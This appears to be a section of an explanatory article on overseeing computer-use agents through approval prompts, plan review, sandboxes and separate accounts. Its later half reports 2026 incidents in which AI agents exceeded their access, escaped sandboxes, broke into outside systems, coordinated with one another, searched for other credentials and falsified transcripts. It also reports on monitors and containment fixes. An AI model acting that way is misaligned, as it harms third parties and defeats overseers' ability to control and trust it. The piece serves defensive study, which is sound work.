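One alternative is to keep approval prompts only for actions with serious consequences. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes matching the level of oversight to an action's impact. Ordinary browsing might need only a log and a check afterwards, while a payment or a deletion would need stricter oversight. The paper also favours actions the user can undo, such as saving a draft or moving a file to a recycle bin, because a careless approval then does less harm.

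The time approvals take is a strong argument for this approach. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took 33 seconds per decision with the best prompt, and at that rate 100 prompts would take 55 minutes. Few users would accept that for routine commands, but half a minute is reasonable before buying a laptop. Somebody still has to decide which actions are serious, and as the invoice example shows, an action can look trivial until someone traces what led to it.

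When a user approves a plan, they judge the goal and the method, which they are more likely to understand than a long command. For the laptop errand, a plan might list the shops, the maximum price and the required features. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent investigates and proposes changes, and normally can't edit the project until the user accepts them. The user can then let auto mode review the individual steps or approve each edit personally.

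A plan can't cover what the agent hasn't yet encountered. The agent reads a planted instruction on the third shop's page after the user has agreed to the plan, so something else has to check that later actions still fit it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite earlier research in which involving users in planning didn't lead them to trust agents appropriately. The agent could also ask for confirmation during the task. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), most agents asked only at the end, and its 48 participants preferred to confirm along the way. Their preference doesn't show that this is safer, though, since people in Yan's study felt equally in control under all three arrangements, including the one that protected them least.

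For high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers depend on), Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves. In one experiment, however, people missed 86 per cent of dangerous commands. The recommendation can still make sense if production changes are rare, the reviewer knows the system, and the request includes enough information to judge it. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6 per cent of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, but a third said they had become less careful over time.

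Some evidence suggests that extra vigilance fades quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers resolved 28 of 71 hidden defects in an agent's finished code. They resolved 12 of 24 when the hidden defect came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small and concern finished code rather than approval prompts, but the results are a reason not to rely on a person's alertness alone, even for a production change. An automated check can first block the problems it detects, leaving the person to judge whether the change should happen at all.

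## Do sandboxes and access limits hold without human judgement?

Sandboxes and access limits hold against persuasion because the operating system enforces them without anyone judging whether an action is sensible. They can still fail in other ways. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company.

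### Limits that need no decision at the time

Operating systems have several ways to restrict a program without asking the user each time:

- **Process isolation** gives each running program its own memory, which other programs can't normally read.
- **File and network limits** specify which files a program may open and which addresses it may contact.
- **Separate accounts** let the operating system apply different limits to different users of one computer, and an agent can have an account too.

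A sandbox usually combines several access limits. The principle for setting them is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task needs. Somebody still has to decide what that access is, but they can do so before the agent reads anything an attacker wrote.

### A file that a persuaded agent can't open

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a design in which the Copilot Actions feature runs under a separate agent account instead of the account of the person logged in. The agent gets its own desktop and has limited access to what the user is doing on theirs. Windows Latest (2025) reports that the agent can reach six standard folders, but nothing else in the user's profile unless the user allows it. The agent's account also can't exceed the permissions of the user who enabled it.

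If *R*(*user*) is the set of files the user may open and *R*(*agent*) is the set the agent may open, then

*R*(*agent*) ⊆ *R*(*user*)

and Windows opens file *f* for the agent only if *f* ∈ *R*(*agent*).

Suppose a user asks the agent to sort the receipts in their Documents folder. One receipt contains planted text telling the agent to open the file where the browser stores saved logins, and the agent follows the instruction. Windows refuses to open the file because the agent's account doesn't have permission. More persuasive text could make the agent try again, but it wouldn't change the account's permissions.

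| File | Agent uses the user's account | Agent has its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt in Documents | Opens | Opens |
| Tax return in Documents | Opens | Opens |
| Browser's saved logins, in an application data folder | Opens | Refused |
| Another person's private files | Refused | Refused |

The refusal protects the saved logins only if no program with wider access opens the file for the agent, as Tymshare's compiler did for its users. The tax return has no such protection, because the permission covers the whole folder. The agent doesn't need the return to sort receipts, so the default is broader than strict least privilege allows.

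Microsoft says it built the agent's workspace on security boundaries that it will defend under its servicing criteria, a commitment it doesn't make for User Account Control. The feature is off by default. According to Microsoft's support text, copied in *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so enables it for every user of the computer.

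Separate accounts also make it easier to find out who did what. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes a newer containment system in which Windows attributes everything an agent does in its session to the agent's own identity. The first release covers only non-interactive sessions, so it probably won't suit an agent that has to click through a program's windows.

### Why useful work needs exceptions

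An agent without network access can't leak a file over the internet, but it also can't do online tasks such as comparing laptop prices. In its March 2026 account of auto mode, Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

Each exception to a sandbox or access limit requires a judgement about what is safe, and its effects can be hard to foresee. If an agent can read *r* files and send data to *d* destinations, there are *r* × *d* possible ways for a file to leave. With 200 readable files, allowing one site for software downloads raises that number from zero to 200 if the agent can also send data there. The person who allowed the site was probably thinking about downloads, not those files. Information-flow control can limit which data goes where, but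 somebody has to label the data first.

People also tend to make exceptions too broad. For example, Claude Code users may allow every shell command for convenience. Auto mode drops permission rules that it recognises as letting an agent run any code, but Anthropic says any list of such rules will be incomplete.

An agent with broad access can do damage without bypassing any restrictions. Anthropic's internal log includes one incident in which an agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another in which an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes both incidents to the model taking more initiative than the user intended. File and network limits could have prevented these incidents only if somebody had withheld the access beforehand.

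### Three ways that limits failed in 2026

A boundary that in principle holds for an AI agent as well as a human can still fail because somebody configured it wrongly, allowed too much access or relied on flawed software. The incidents of 2026 include all three kinds of failure.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environments were misconfigured and connected to the open internet, so the models had no working network limit to bypass.

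Nobody at Anthropic noticed the four cases at the time. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found all four and no others as severe.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity challenge. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The network connection worked as configured, but it gave the model far more access than the challenge required.

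**Software flaws.** OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests in sandboxes without internet access, except for an internal service that supplied software packages. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says OpenAI had tested this sandbox, but agents used previously unknown flaws in the package service to get past the restrictions. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

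METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of the attack on Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

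Agents also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. A record of an agent's actions is therefore more reliable if the agent cannot alter it.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the text points out every important removal. METR's investigation did not cover the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, so that part of the account comes from OpenAI.

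In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind an access or payment restriction, and got around limits on its tool for reading web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the impact was minimal, but Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company doesn't say how many incidents it found or in what share of runs they occurred.

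### Why agents find gaps that people leave alone

Access limits have always had gaps, but they worked well enough partly because most people don't look for the gaps. An employee who can't open a folder usually asks for access or does something else. Anthropic describes a coding agent that hit a login error and started searching for other credentials instead of asking permission.

Agents also work in large numbers. METR reports that OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of them. As with repeated attempts at a CAPTCHA, more agents make it more likely that one will succeed. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular gap, 20,000 agents searching independently would have about an 86 per cent chance of at least one finding it.

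OpenAI's agents also shared what they found, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others.

Impossible tasks made the agents search harder. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their main message board during it. An agent on an ordinary errand can also face an impossible task, such as finding a laptop at a price no shop offers, but it would usually have much less reason to break into anything.

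Security specialists disagree about how much the models' behaviour matters. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar treats the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents mainly as failures of containment and argues that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. McKerchar wrote it for Sophos, a security company with a commercial interest in that conclusion.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic accepts that containment failed but also blames the models. It says they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task and may have explained away evidence that the systems they had reached were real.

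Both explanations can be right. Better-behaved models would test a boundary less often, but only containment can stop a model that does. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than 100-fold when a model ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT, but running it that way doesn't fix a flaw in the sandbox.

### Were these only test conditions?

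The most serious incidents happened after testers had asked the models to attack computer systems and had turned off or reduced the usual safeguards. In the Hugging Face incident, an internal research model that OpenAI never released did most of the damage. Anthropic adds that cybersecurity tests reward persistence and are run many thousands of times. Because these conditions are unusual, the incidents are weak evidence of how often a shopping agent would break into a server.

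OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate may benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

The October cases are harder to dismiss as the result of hacking tests because, according to Rijo, Anthropic's review also covered tests that gave Claude internet access to grade it on real-world tasks. An agent doing ordinary work can also get past a restriction because the restriction blocks its task. Without incident rates, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how likely this is.

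The test setting also does less to excuse the failed boundaries themselves, because a sandbox is supposed to contain a program however badly it behaves. A company that runs customers' agents could make the same configuration mistake or rely on a package service with the same flaws.

### What the developers changed

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. Anthropic temporarily stopped cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

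Some of the changes strengthen limits that don't depend on human judgement in the moment. Anthropic says the July incidents showed that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since moved its high-risk cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation. As part of a wider effort that mostly predated the incidents, it also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and gave fewer accounts standing access to sensitive systems. OpenAI is isolating risky work further, so that one compromised program or service can't by itself give an agent access to the internet.

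Extra layers help most when they fail independently. If two layers each fail independently in 1 per cent of cases, both fail together in 0.01 per cent. The benefit is much smaller if the same mistake causes both to fail.

Anthropic also asked outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules. Tests should normally run without internet access, and testers should verify that it is blocked before each test begins. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, and let the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet instead of saying it has no access, which may be false.

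Other changes add monitoring, which brings back judgement by a model or a person. Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The agents can keep working during that time unless software has already stopped them.

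Misconfigurations also still occur. When Anthropic checked recent tests in its own sandboxes, it found several that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. It found no case in which a model broke through the sandbox itself.

After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. A shopping agent's developer can't turn off access because the agent needs the web to do its job.
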